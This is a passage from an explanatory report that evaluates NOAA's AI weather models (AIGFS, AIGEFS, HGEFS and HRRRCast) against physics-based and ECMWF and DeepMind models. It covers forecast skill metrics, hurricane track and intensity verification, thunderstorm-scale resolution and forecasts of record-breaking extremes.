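The physics-based model's score falls from 0.62 on day eight to 0.54 on day nine, so it crosses the 0.6 threshold after 8 + 0.02/0.08 = 8.25 days. The AI model's score is 0.66 on day eight and falls at the same rate, so it crosses after 8 + 0.06/0.08 = 8.75 days, a gain of 12 hours.

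The ACC difference of 0.04 is equivalent here to 12 hours of extra forecast. The gain in hours depends on the ACC threshold, so a claim of "a day of extra skill" means little unless the threshold is given. At the 0.8 threshold used in ECMWF's own long-running chart, the same two models cross at 5.75 and about 6.14 days, a gain of only nine hours.

### Does AIGFS catch up with ECMWF?

The GFS is easier to beat than ECMWF's physics-based model, which it has trailed for decades. Haiden and colleagues estimate that ECMWF leads the other centers by about a third of a day in large-scale forecasts for the northern extratropics. They estimate that AI models lead ECMWF's physics-based model by about the same amount.

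The best direct comparison comes from an international project that the World Meteorological Organization supports. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from 11 institutions, including some from NOAA's physics-based and AI models. Each model made 122 ten-day forecasts, one starting every third day of 2024. To avoid favoring any center, the researchers scored the forecasts against analyses from five centers, weighted equally.

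The main results are for temperature at 500 hectopascals. As usual, ECMWF's physics-based model had smaller errors than a cluster of physics-based models from other centers. NOAA's AI model, which the project describes as Tabas and colleagues' adaptation of GraphCast, had errors close to those of ECMWF's physics-based model. ECMWF's AI model had smaller errors than both.

NOAA has roughly caught up with the ECMWF model it trailed for decades, but ECMWF has meanwhile moved ahead with its own AI. If both centers gained about a third of a day, as estimated, the gap between their best single forecasts has hardly changed.

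Even the tie with ECMWF's physics-based model is less impressive than it looks. By day ten, all the AI models in the project had lost much of the energy in their winds at scales below about 2,000 kilometers. This blurring lowers the RMSE, so at an equal RMSE the sharper physics-based forecast contains more information. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues call the AI models' advantage on this measure "potentially superficial". Britain and Canada avoided most of the blurring by steering their physics-based models with AI forecasts, and these hybrids also matched ECMWF's physics-based model.

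Most of the AI models' forecasts also drifted colder as they went further out. The researchers suspect the cause is a mismatch between ERA5 and the analyses used for fine-tuning. If AIGFS has this drift, it should be among the easier faults to correct because it is systematic.

A second set of runs tested how much the starting analysis matters. NOAA's AI model made smaller errors from day three to day seven when it started from ECMWF's analysis instead of NOAA's own. One explanation is that ECMWF's analysis is better and the model benefits from it. Another is that the model works best with data similar to its training data, which included ERA5 and ECMWF analyses. The project team hopes to learn more from the German AI model, which has never trained on ECMWF data.

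Some of ECMWF's remaining lead therefore probably comes from its analysis. Consistent with this, Haiden and colleagues found that when ECMWF ran GraphCast from its own analyses, GraphCast's upper-air skill was very similar to that of ECMWF's AI model. NOAA could gain more from improving GDAS than from replacing the network, at least for large-scale weather.

The tie also applies to 2024, and ECMWF has upgraded its physics-based model twice since then. According to Haiden and Chevallier, the November 2024 upgrade improved medium-range scores outside the tropics by several percent. ECMWF released new versions of both its physics-based and AI models on 12 May 2026. AI models tend to lose part of their lead as physics-based models improve, unless their developers retrain them on recent analyses, which NOAA did only in July.

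That retraining makes the 2024 forecasts a poor test for AIGFS 1.1. The current GFS dates from March 2021, so if NOAA used four consecutive years of its analyses, they must include 2024. The test would then cover weather that was in the training data. The project's organizers expect the same problem with other centers' new models and have not yet chosen a replacement test.

### The ensembles

There is much less evidence about AIGEFS because the international project left out ensembles. AIGEFS's obvious rival is AIFS ENS, ECMWF's AI ensemble. Haiden and Chevallier report that ECMWF's AI models typically have medium-range errors 5% to 15% smaller than those of their physics-based counterparts. NOAA's developers, by contrast, called AIGEFS comparable to GEFS. If both descriptions are right, AIGEFS has not narrowed the gap with ECMWF's best ensemble.

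By contrast, NOAA claims that AIGEFS gains an extra day of skill over GEFS. That would put AIGEFS well ahead of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble if that ensemble leads GEFS by about as much as ECMWF's single forecast leads the GFS, which is another reason to treat the claim with caution.

Private companies also rank the models. Climate Impact Company's *AIFS ENS and ECM ENS Remain Top North America Medium-range Forecast Models* (2026) compared temperature forecasts for six to ten days ahead at the end of last winter. ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles did best, and GraphCast was competitive. The scores cover only the previous 7 and 30 days, which is too short to show much about which model is better, because Lang and colleagues found that GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model can each lead the other for weeks at a time.

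### How forecasters use the new guidance

NOAA expects forecasters to supplement AIGFS's forecasts rather than use them directly. In WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026), Jacob Carley of the Environmental Modeling Center describes how they might use the model for a nor'easter, a winter storm that moves up the East Coast. AIGFS should give them a better storm track, to which they would add local detail from finer physics-based models and their own knowledge of the area. Carley acknowledges that forecasting in mountains remains difficult because the AI models use a coarse grid. He expects the 62-member hybrid to help forecasters judge how confident to be in forecasts three to six days ahead.

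A nor'easter tested this advice within weeks. On 22 and 23 February 2026, a blizzard left nearly 20 inches of snow in New York's Central Park and 37.9 inches in Providence, Rhode Island. Claims Journal's *AI Got Beat by Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC's Blizzard* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the GFS consistently predicted a major storm while AI models gave less certain forecasts. Many forecasters distrusted the GFS because of its past record and waited until Friday afternoon, two days before the storm, to mention that more than a foot of snow might fall. Bob Oravec, a senior forecaster at the national Weather Prediction Center, said AI models had not made such storms much easier to forecast.

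The Eyewall's *Recapping the mammoth Blizzard of 2026* (2026), written by a meteorologist, compares the models' precipitation maps from the Friday morning before the storm. The GFS was somewhat too wet but correctly had more precipitation over Delaware, Long Island and southeastern New England, and AIGFS gave a broadly similar forecast. ECMWF's physics-based model was much too dry, and its AI model did somewhat better. The ECMWF AI model had shown a strong signal for the storm on Tuesday morning, but lost it that night and didn't fully recover it until Friday.

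By Friday, the forecasts differed more between NOAA and ECMWF than between machine-learning and conventional models. This may be because AIGFS and the GFS start from the same analysis, while ECMWF's two models share a different one. If GDAS happened to capture the young storm better, both of NOAA's models would have benefited. One storm can't prove this, but AIGFS and the GFS aren't fully independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between AIGFS and an ECMWF model.

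Systematic evaluations by forecasters have mostly looked at questions other than everyday accuracy since the launch. In spring 2025, before the launch, participants in NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed, where forecasters try out new tools, rated five AI models on forecasts of severe weather a week ahead (NOAA, 2025). ECMWF has gathered broader feedback on its own AI models from its member countries. According to Haiden and Chevallier, the members found them less "jumpy", meaning the forecast for a given day changes less from one run to the next. They also reported that wind forecasts improved more over flat land than over complex terrain.

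Soon after AIGFS began running, a storm chaser in the Stormtrack forum thread *AIGFS model joins the ECMWF AIFS in artificial intelligence-based forecasts* asked what the new models' known biases were, and said it was nearly impossible for anyone but a full-time meteorologist to keep up with so many changing models. Experienced forecasters correct for a model's biases almost automatically, but they need a season or two to learn them. NOAA upgraded AIGFS after seven months, so some of what forecasters learned in its first winter may no longer apply in its second.

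## Hurricane track and intensity forecasts

At launch, NOAA reported that AIGFS predicted hurricane tracks better than the GFS but intensity less well. The track is the path of the storm's center. Intensity is the storm's highest wind near the surface, averaged over one minute. A model can predict one well and the other badly because they depend on air movements of very different sizes.

### Why a good track can come with a bad intensity

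A hurricane drifts with the air around it. The winds that carry it belong to highs and troughs that can be thousands of kilometers wide, which a 28-kilometer grid represents easily. A track forecast is therefore mostly a forecast of large-scale winds, which AI models predict well. But even a 1-meter-per-second error in the steering wind puts the forecast position off by 86 kilometers after one day and by more than 430 after five.

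The strongest winds blow in the eyewall, a ring of thunderstorms typically 20 to 50 kilometers from the center. If the wind is calm at the center, peaks at 60 meters a second 30 kilometers out, and falls to 40 at 60 kilometers, its average over a 28-kilometer stretch around the peak is only about 50 meters a second. Models usually underestimate the peak by more than this, because they need several grid cells to represent a feature properly.

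The training data have the same limit. ERA5's grid is about 31 kilometers wide. GDAS output comes from a 13-kilometer system, but Tabas and colleagues trained on a quarter-degree copy. The squared-error loss function then weakened the storms further. GraphCast also receives no sea-surface temperatures, so it has only indirect information about the warm water that supplies a hurricane's energy.

Physics-based global models have a similar problem with the grid. The GFS and ECMWF's model are good for track but not for intensity, according to *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do*, Cangialosi's slides for the National Hurricane Center, which issues the official US hurricane forecasts. NOAA's regional hurricane model, HAFS, is good for intensity and less good for track. One version of HAFS follows the storm with a moving grid that has 1.8-kilometer spacing, fine enough to resolve the eyewall.

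### Typhoon Gaemi and the tests before launch

NOAA's developers tested their networks on the storms of 2024, using live forecasts. Their main example is Typhoon Gaemi, which hit Taiwan and then eastern China in July and peaked at the equivalent of a category 4 hurricane. Tabas and colleagues compared the fine-tuned GraphCast with the GFS for runs started between 00 UTC on 20 July and 12 UTC on 25 July.

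The first of these AI runs wrongly took the typhoon to the left of its actual path. The next two, started 6 and 12 hours later, correctly predicted landfall on Taiwan's northeastern coast more than four days ahead. The GFS runs from the same two times took the storm too far to the right. After Gaemi reached China, the GFS track wrongly turned west, while the AI track correctly went north. The AI forecasts also changed less from one run to the next.

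Gaemi is a good illustration of what a better track is worth, but the developers chose it, and it is one storm. A forecaster who had only the first AI run would also have been misled. The broader statistics are less clear-cut:

| | North Atlantic | Western North Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Track, compared with the GFS | Better | Slightly better to day 5, worse afterward |
| Intensity, compared with the GFS | Worse at all lead times | Worse to day 5, better afterward |

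Tabas and colleagues conclude that track forecasts improved significantly at about five to six days in both the Atlantic and the western Pacific, and Wang and colleagues repeated this claim shortly before the launch. The detailed results support the claim for the Atlantic, but for the western Pacific they support only a slight gain up to day 5, and the sample beyond that was very small.

The fine-tuned version had larger intensity errors in the Atlantic than the retrained one. However, live forecasts from both exist only from 11 September 2024, so the two can be compared on the same storms only for the later part of the season.

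A university study, *Enhancing Near Real Time AI-NWP Hurricane Forecasts* (Sudharsan, Singh and colleagues, 2025), found a similar track advantage for DeepMind's unmodified 13-level GraphCast, started from GFS data for four Atlantic hurricanes of 2024. Five days ahead, GraphCast's track errors were 30% to 40% smaller than those of HWRFx, an experimental physics-based hurricane model. For Hurricane Beryl, HWRFx predicted a path too far west, while GraphCast predicted a landfall near Houston, close to the actual one, but at the wrong time. This was a fairly easy test, because regional hurricane models such as HWRFx are not the strongest at tracks.

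The same team varied the soil moisture in HWRFx. Wetter soil moved Beryl's path west and drier soil moved it east, and the paths separated about 350 kilometers from the coast. GraphCast doesn't receive soil moisture data either, and the researchers argue that adding it would improve forecasts near land. That may be right, but in their test GraphCast predicted the landfall better than HWRFx even without soil moisture.

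### The hybrid ensemble

Wang and colleagues report an "appreciable improvement" in hurricane track forecasts for HGEFS, but less accurate intensity forecasts than those from GEFS. They give no figures for either result. Pooling the two ensembles cancels some of their errors in the steering winds, but not their intensity errors, because both ensembles tend to make storms too weak.

Suppose a hurricane has winds of 100 knots (185 kilometers an hour), the GEFS members average 80 knots and the AIGEFS members average 60. The pooled average is 70 knots, which is closer to the actual wind speed than the AIGEFS average but further from it than the GEFS average. The mean wind map in the HGEFS files can show an even weaker storm if the eyewall's position differs among the members.

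NOAA said in its launch release, reprinted by WeatherNation, that it was still working on HGEFS's hurricane intensity forecasts. NOAA upgraded AIGFS to version 1.1 in July 2026, but the National Weather Service mentions no change to the ensembles in its notice of the upgrade.

### What "comparable to the GFS" means

The National Weather Service says AIGFS 1.1 forecasts hurricane intensity better, and NOAA writes in its change log that intensity is "now comparable to the GFS forecast". The GFS's own record is public, but neither source gives an error figure, a list of storms or a number of forecasts for AIGFS, so the claim can't be checked.

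After each season, the Hurricane Center reconstructs every storm's path and strength from all the available observations and compares the forecasts with this "best track". The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position. The intensity error is the absolute difference in peak wind. Because some seasons are harder to forecast than others, the center also computes skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a baseline. The baseline is a simple statistical forecast that uses the storm's recent behavior and the history of past storms, but no information about the current weather around the storm.

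*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives these average errors for the Atlantic, with distances converted here to kilometers. Google DeepMind's hurricane model is a separate, newer system that NOAA did not use to build AIGFS.

| Forecast | Track, 1 day | Track, 3 days | Track, 5 days | Intensity, 1 day | Intensity, 3 days | Intensity, 5 days |
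|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Center | 58 km | 151 km | 312 km | 9.3 kt | 14.6 kt | 20.4 kt |
| DeepMind hurricane model | 49 km | 123 km | 321 km | 9.4 kt | 14.6 kt | 21.9 kt |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 70 km | 190 km | 323 km | 14.8 kt | 29.6 kt | 35.3 kt |
| HAFS, version A | 84 km | 198 km | 334 km | 10.7 kt | 16.2 kt | 21.8 kt |
| GFS | 85 km | 238 km | 671 km | 12.8 kt | 25.8 kt | 32.2 kt |
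| Statistical baseline | 164 km | 544 km | 794 km | 13.7 kt | 31.0 kt | 37.3 kt |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 103 | 59 | 174 | 104 | 59 |

For forecasts three days ahead, the GFS had an intensity skill of 17%, compared with 48% for HAFS and 53% for the Hurricane Center. If AIGFS now predicts intensity as well as the GFS does, NOAA has fixed a defect that the neural network introduced, but forecasters still have much better tools for intensity.

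The GFS's Atlantic hurricane tracks were also easy to beat in 2025. WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports a preliminary analysis in which the GFS's five-day track error was its highest in 20 years. The mean of the GEFS, NOAA's physics-based ensemble, had a five-day error of 356 kilometers. An AI model could have cut the GFS's error by 40% and still been less accurate than the GEFS mean. The GFS did much better in the eastern Pacific, with a five-day error of 295 kilometers.

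The GFS scores are for a slightly outdated forecast because the newest run arrives too late. The National Hurricane Center issues its 12 UTC forecast at 15 UTC, but forecasters don't have the 12 UTC GFS run until about 16 UTC. They use the 06 UTC run instead, shifted so that the storm starts from its observed position and strength. The center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* (2026) appears to include shifted versions of AIGFS and AIGEFS too, so this step apparently remains despite the AI models' speed.

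### Google DeepMind's hurricane model in 2025

The Hurricane Center first used AI models in its live forecasting in the 2025 season. DeepMind's model is an ensemble, and the center scores its mean. In the Atlantic, the model had smaller track errors than the official forecast for the first four days, including 18% smaller errors at three days. By day five, the official forecast was slightly better. The model's intensity errors were about the same as the center's from one to four days ahead.

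In the eastern Pacific, its advantage in track forecasts was larger and came later. Its five-day track error was 162 kilometers, compared with 207 for the center and 295 for the GFS. The official intensity forecast was better at every lead time. The comparison leaves out the season's first two Atlantic storms and first five Pacific storms because DeepMind's model was not yet available.

Matching the center's intensity forecasts was the more surprising result, because 2025 had many cases of rapid intensification, which the center defines as a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes, which accounted for about 10% of the forecasts. In the center's three-year comparison, its own forecasters still detected rapid intensification more often than the model guidance did.

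### The 2026 season

The Hurricane Center's model list of 1 June 2026 had separate entries for AIGFS and AIGEFS, but none of the center's consensus forecasts, which combine several models, included either. Its main track consensus averaged DeepMind's model with five physics-based forecasts, including the GEFS mean. NOAA's AI models were just starting their first hurricane season in operation, so leaving them out was a reasonable precaution.

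Published results for the season mostly concern DeepMind's model. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, compared forecasts through 6 September across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. According to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones. Its intensity forecasts were about as good as the center's. The best intensity forecasts came from a consensus that corrects its member models for their past biases. The article doesn't give scores for NOAA's AI models.

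DeepMind's forecasts were sometimes erratic. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in early September, the model had the smallest overall track error, but its forecasts jumped back and forth before settling on a shift to the east. The Hurricane Center moved its forecast east gradually, and Franklin thought it had found the right track sooner and with steadier timing. Officials deciding whether to evacuate an island may prefer a slightly less accurate forecast that doesn't reverse itself every six hours.

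The Atlantic's only hurricane of the year, Isaias, provided the clearest test. It made landfall near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a category 2 storm. Conventional models had at first forecast a track toward southeastern Louisiana, roughly 300 kilometers farther west. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The model's intensity forecast was less accurate than the Hurricane Center's, which blends several models.

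A weather technology company, HurriLab, included AIGEFS in its analysis of the storm. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, describes the results, which rank the ensembles by their fair energy score. In its standard form, this extends the CRPS from single numbers to positions on a map:

score = (1/M) × Σ_m d(x_m, o) − 1/(2M(M − 1)) × Σ_m Σ_n d(x_m, x_n)

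Here d is the distance between two positions, x_m is the position in one member's forecast and o is the storm's real position. Lower scores are better. If every member puts the storm at the same point, 200 kilometers from its real position, the score is 200. If half the members of a large ensemble are exactly right and the other half are 400 kilometers off, the average distance is still 200, but the score is about 100 because the ensemble included the right answer. Dividing by M(M − 1) keeps larger ensembles from scoring better just because they are larger.

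DeepMind's models scored best on Isaias. ECMWF's AI ensemble and AIGEFS came next, and both beat the physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA by a wide margin. The physics-based ensembles had track errors more than double the five-year average and forecast landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late.

AIGEFS and GEFS share their starting states, so AIGEFS must have done much better on Isaias because of how the two systems moved the storm forward. One storm isn't enough to tell how often the network will have the advantage.

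The HGEFS mean would have run between the good AIGEFS track and the bad GEFS track, though the wide spread could still have shown forecasters that the landfall was uncertain. NOAA doesn't appear to have published HGEFS's results for the storm, or any hurricane scores for AIGFS in 2026.

### What DeepMind trained differently

NOAA trained AIGFS and AIGEFS only on analyses. According to the Hurricane Center's list, DeepMind trained its hurricane model on ERA5 and IBTrACS, an international archive of the positions and strengths of past storms, then fine-tuned it on ECMWF data. The archive gives each storm's estimated peak wind, which a quarter-degree analysis smooths out.

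If a hurricane had winds of 120 knots but the analysis shows only 80, a network trained only on the analysis gets its best score by forecasting 80. The loss function in AIGFS 1.1 can keep the network from weakening the forecast storm to 60 knots, but it can't correct the analysis's 40-knot error. A network also trained on storm records can learn how the broad pattern around a hurricane relates to the storm's estimated real strength.

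According to the list, DeepMind's model has a 28-kilometer grid, the same as AIGFS. A model with a coarse grid can therefore still forecast intensity well if it has another source of information about peak winds.

ECMWF's results suggest that a newer network alone doesn't ensure good intensity forecasts. WPLG Local 10 reports that ECMWF's AI model had essentially negative intensity skill in 2025, despite promising track forecasts, and warns that ECMWF's AI ensemble also makes hurricanes too weak. That ensemble is newer than GraphCast, but the Hurricane Center doesn't list storm records in its training data. This suggests that the records are an important part of DeepMind's advantage, though the systems differ in other ways too.

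NOAA's choice of GraphCast looks better for tracks than for intensity. AIGEFS came close to ECMWF's newer ensemble on Isaias's track, and GraphCast's best predictions are of large-scale steering winds. NOAA could train a network on storm records to forecast intensity, but GraphCast's 83 output fields don't include a storm's peak wind, so the developers would have to add it or build a second model. DeepMind's hurricane model had not yet been through a hurricane season when NOAA's developers began testing GraphCast.

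Correcting the forecasts after they are produced would take fewer resources. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a small AI correction for its single forecast. WPLG Local 10 reports that this cut the intensity error to a third in tests on the storms of 2025. NOAA could try the same with AIGFS. It already has HAFS for detailed intensity forecasts.

### How little one season can prove

The 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic table amount to far fewer than 59 independent tests. The Hurricane Center makes a new forecast every six hours, so one long-lived hurricane can contribute dozens, and forecasts for the same storm tend to share errors. A five-day forecast also counts only if the storm still exists five days later, which leaves out short-lived storms.

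If the 59 forecasts came from six storms, and the difference between two models' errors typically varied by 100 kilometers from storm to storm, the average difference would have an uncertainty of 100/√6, or about 41 kilometers. Treating all 59 forecasts as independent would give 13 kilometers, which is far too small. The 9-kilometer gap between DeepMind's model and the Hurricane Center at five days is smaller than either figure, so it could easily be due to chance. The GFS's deficit of more than 300 kilometers is much harder to explain by chance.

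A Google DeepMind representative also warned against judging the model on one storm, according to a report carried by KION, a California television station. The warning was about Hurricane Melissa in 2025, but it applies equally to Isaias.

NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named storms in the Atlantic, of which only Isaias became a hurricane, with top winds of 120 miles an hour. At least two of the ten formed before NOAA upgraded AIGFS to version 1.1 on 27 July. The Atlantic season therefore includes only one hurricane for testing whether version 1.1 forecasts intensity better, as claimed. The Pacific had a record number of storms and should provide a larger sample.

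The Hurricane Center published its verification of its 2025 forecasts at the end of March 2026. If it keeps to that schedule, the first official scores for AIGFS and AIGEFS could appear in spring 2027. The center included only models that were available for at least two-thirds of the forecasts. AIGFS and AIGEFS should be able to meet that requirement because they run four times a day.

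## Thunderstorms, local detail and record-breaking weather

A hurricane's eyewall is too narrow for the AIGFS grid, and most thunderstorms are smaller than a single grid cell. At 40° north, about the latitude of Philadelphia and Denver, a quarter-degree cell measures 28 by 21 kilometers and covers roughly 590 square kilometers. For storms of typical size, it compares with a 3-kilometer grid like this:

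| Feature | Assumed size | AIGFS cells | Cells on a 3-km grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single thunderstorm | 10 km across | 0.13 | 9 |
| Large rotating storm | 25 km across | 0.8 | 55 |
| Line of storms | 200 by 20 km | 7 | 440 |

A model may represent a storm poorly even when the storm spans several grid cells. NOAA's High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a physics-based model, has covered the contiguous United States on a 3-kilometer grid since 2014. In *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting*, Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026) put its effective resolution, the smallest scale it represents realistically, at about 21 kilometers, or seven cell widths. Seven cell widths on the AIGFS grid would be nearly 200 kilometers.

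The six-hour gap between AIGFS maps is just as limiting. A storm moving at 50 kilometers an hour travels 300 kilometers in that time. If the conditions that favor tornadoes last one hour, the chance that a map falls within that hour is one in six. Those conditions also depend on how the wind changes with height in the lowest kilometer or two of the atmosphere, where AIGFS has only three pressure levels (1,000, 925 and 850 hectopascals).

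AIGFS can forecast days ahead that a region will have the unstable air and changing winds that severe storms need. Feldmann, Beucler and colleagues (2024) tested how well GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and an older NVIDIA model, FourCastNet, forecast these conditions. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather matched or beat ECMWF's physics-based model. AIGFS should have similar skill because it uses GraphCast's architecture, but a forecast of favorable conditions over Oklahoma doesn't identify which county will get the storm.

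Mountains cause a similar problem. A valley 5 kilometers wide fits inside one grid cell, so it is too small for the model to represent, as is the wind it channels. Nath and colleagues' study of African rainfall found that GraphCast and two other AI models did better than ECMWF's physics-based model in wet regions, but worse in dry, high country. They attribute the worse results to the physics-based model's finer grid, which represents the effect of mountains on rain more accurately.

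### The Rapid Refresh Forecast System

NOAA uses physics-based models with finer grids for this kind of weather. The newest is the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS), in operation since November 2026. It has 65 layers, according to slides by the National Weather Service (2026). The model runs hourly, with four runs a day extending to 84 hours and the others to 18 hours, according to the National Weather Service's technical notice, *Implementation of the Rapid Refresh Forecast System* (2026). NOAA's launch announcement gives a lead time of seven days, but the technical notice is more likely to be right.

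The RRFS also runs five ensemble members four times a day. A companion system, REFS, combines them with the main forecast, the six equivalent forecasts from six hours earlier and, over the contiguous United States, two HRRR forecasts. It uses these 14 forecasts to calculate the probabilities of events such as flash floods.

The RRFS and REFS replace four regional systems, the oldest of which forecasters had used for decades. In the National Weather Service's *Webinar Notes* (2026), one user objected to losing the North American Mesoscale model (NAM) without a season to compare it with its successor. The agency answered that it didn't have the computing power or bandwidth to run and distribute both. NOAA could add AIGFS without retiring anything, but the RRFS, a 3-kilometer physics-based model, had to replace older models.

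The National Weather Service says the RRFS performs as well as or better than the systems it replaces, though it may forecast too much heavy rain. It probably does worse than the NAM when cold air gets trapped against the eastern side of the Appalachians. The HRRR will stay in service until a later version of the RRFS, with a new core, is ready to replace it.

### HRRRCast, an AI model on a 3-kilometer grid

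HRRRCast is NOAA's attempt to get the same detail from a neural network. It covers the contiguous United States with 1.9 million grid points, spaced 3 kilometers apart. The network takes in the latest HRRR analysis and the GFS forecast for the hours ahead, and predicts how the weather will change over the next one, three or six hours. It then repeats the step on its own output, as AIGFS does. The GFS forecast provides information about weather approaching from outside the area HRRRCast covers.

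Unlike GraphCast, HRRRCast is a convolutional network, which updates each point using the 3-by-3 block of points around it. To connect places farther apart, it also works on coarser versions of the map, with spacings of 6, 12 and 24 kilometers, before returning to the full grid. It makes its ensemble by diffusion, as GenCast does.

*HRRRCast* (2025) describes the first version, which was trained on three years of data at 6-kilometer spacing. Carpenter and colleagues trained the current version on almost nine years of data at the full 3-kilometer spacing. This took about six weeks on eight NVIDIA H100 processors, less than half the maximum processor time that NOAA could have used to retrain GraphCast.

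The researchers also changed the loss function. More than 90% of the training samples contain little or no heavy weather, so a network can achieve a low average error while forecasting violent storms poorly. The new loss weights errors in rain and radar echoes up to three times as heavily when the event is rare. They found that a weight of five improved rain forecasts little further and was generally worse than three for radar echoes. Some other short-range forecasting systems use weights of up to 800.

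Carpenter and colleagues tested HRRRCast on live forecasts from 20 March to 9 October 2026. For radar echoes, they used the critical success index:

CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

Radar operators measure echo strength in decibels (dBZ), and 40 dBZ usually means a strong thunderstorm. A single HRRRCast forecast scored higher than the HRRR at 20 dBZ, about the same at 30 and slightly lower at 40. The HRRRCast ensemble did better than the HRRR at all three thresholds, but that compares many forecasts with one. HRRRCast also had smaller errors in humidity and wind near the ground.

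A second test, from late July to early October, compared HRRRCast's ensemble with HREF, the physics-based ensemble that NOAA was about to retire. HRRRCast's error in three-hour rainfall was 9% smaller. It was also more reliable for the heaviest rain, at least 25 millimeters in three hours. When HREF gave its highest probabilities for such rain, the rain fell only about 16% of the time, compared with 39% for HRRRCast. But HRRRCast's members were much too alike, and HREF gave better probabilities for light and moderate rain. REFS has since replaced HREF, so HRRRCast now needs a similar test against REFS.

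HRRRCast tends to put storms in the right place but give them the wrong shape. The researchers divided the average size of observed storms by the average size of forecast storms:

fragmentation = average observed area / average forecast area

HRRRCast often forecast strong storms at only about half to three-quarters of their real size, with a ratio of observed to forecast size between 1.3 and 2.0. The HRRR's ratio was around 0.7, so its storms were about 40% too large.

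Carpenter and colleagues suspect that hourly steps are part of the cause. A physics-based model simulates a storm in steps of a few seconds, while each HRRRCast step covers an hour, in which a storm can form, split and merge. The training data may also contribute, because the network learned from HRRR output, which has its own distortions. For rainfall, it learned from HRRR forecasts instead of analyses, because the analyses contain no usable rainfall. Training on radar observations could remove this problem.

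HRRRCast is not operational. NOAA lists it under Project EAGLE, the National Weather Service called it experimental in June 2026, and Carpenter and colleagues still described its runs as "near-real-time" in October. If NOAA adopted it, HRRRCast would still need the HRRR's analyses and the GFS's forecasts, so it could add ensemble members that take little compute to run, but it could not replace the physics-based models.

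### Forecasting weather that has never happened before

A finer grid doesn't help a neural network forecast weather that is missing from its training data. The equations in a physics-based model apply at 45 °C as they do at 35 °C, although its approximate formulas may be less reliable at the higher temperature. A neural network learns only from the range of weather in its training data, and nothing in its design guarantees a realistic forecast outside that range.

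The best-known evidence that this matters is *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared ECMWF's HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and the Chinese model FuXi on heat, cold and wind that broke the records in ERA5. Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, reports thousands of such events. One heatwave can break records in many neighboring grid cells, so the number of independent weather events is smaller.

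HRES had smaller errors than the AI models for all three kinds of record at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records, and the ones they predicted were too mild. Their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. These results are directly relevant to AIGFS because the test included the 13-level GraphCast that NOAA started from when it built AIGFS.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that the comparison was unfair. Suppose Friday's high is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, and the record is 41 °C. A network trained to minimize squared error forecasts the average, 39 °C, so it would never predict a record in this case. HRES makes one physically possible forecast, which would exceed the record a quarter of the time.

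This explains why AI models predict too few records, but it doesn't explain their larger errors. If the high reaches 42 °C, the average is wrong by 3 degrees, while a forecast picked at random from the four values has an RMSE of 3.7 degrees. The average should therefore be closer even on record days, provided both models have the same information and no bias.

HRES must have had another advantage, and Wessel and colleagues' own data suggest one. On record-hot days, HRES was warmer than the mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time, while a random member of a well-built ensemble would be warmer only about half the time. The finer grid of HRES may be one reason, since the ensemble's grid cells were twice as wide in 2022.

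Another possibility is that the AI forecasts contain the right information but are consistently too mild. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) supports this. Its method converts each model's forecasts into the best probabilities that a statistical correction could produce and scores them. If a model forecasts 38 °C whenever the temperature reaches 41 °C, the correction removes the 3-degree error. After this step, GraphCast, when started from ECMWF analyses, generally beat HRES on records for the month. The correction uses hindsight, so a real forecasting center would gain less.

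The two results are compatible. A forecaster who takes the temperature directly from a GraphCast map may underestimate a record heatwave, but a good post-processing system could still produce better forecasts from GraphCast than from HRES.

### AI ensembles on record heat

Wessel and colleagues tested ensembles, which avoided the problem of comparing an average with a single outcome. They used forecasts of 2-meter temperature over land in 2022, up to five days ahead, from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and two Google models, one based on GenCast and the other WeatherNext 2. A record was any temperature above the highest ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and time of day.

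The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record occurs, 0 if it doesn't). A record counts as missed if it is higher than every ensemble member's forecast.

| Ensemble | Records missed, scored against HRES analyses | Records missed, scored against weather stations | Improvement in Brier score at 3 days, against HRES analyses |
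|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | 39–45% | 62–63% | – |
| The same, statistically corrected | 9–16% | Not given | 14% |
| GenCast version | 11–21% | 50–52% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 50–52% | 24% |

The AI ensembles clearly did better than the uncorrected physics-based one. A simple statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble removed most of the difference in missed records, but the AI ensembles still gave better probabilities.

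The result depends partly on which dataset is used to identify the records. ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and the HRES analyses 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. When scored against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble gave better probabilities at some lead times. The best evidence that the advantage is real comes from station readings, where WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records three days ahead was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's.

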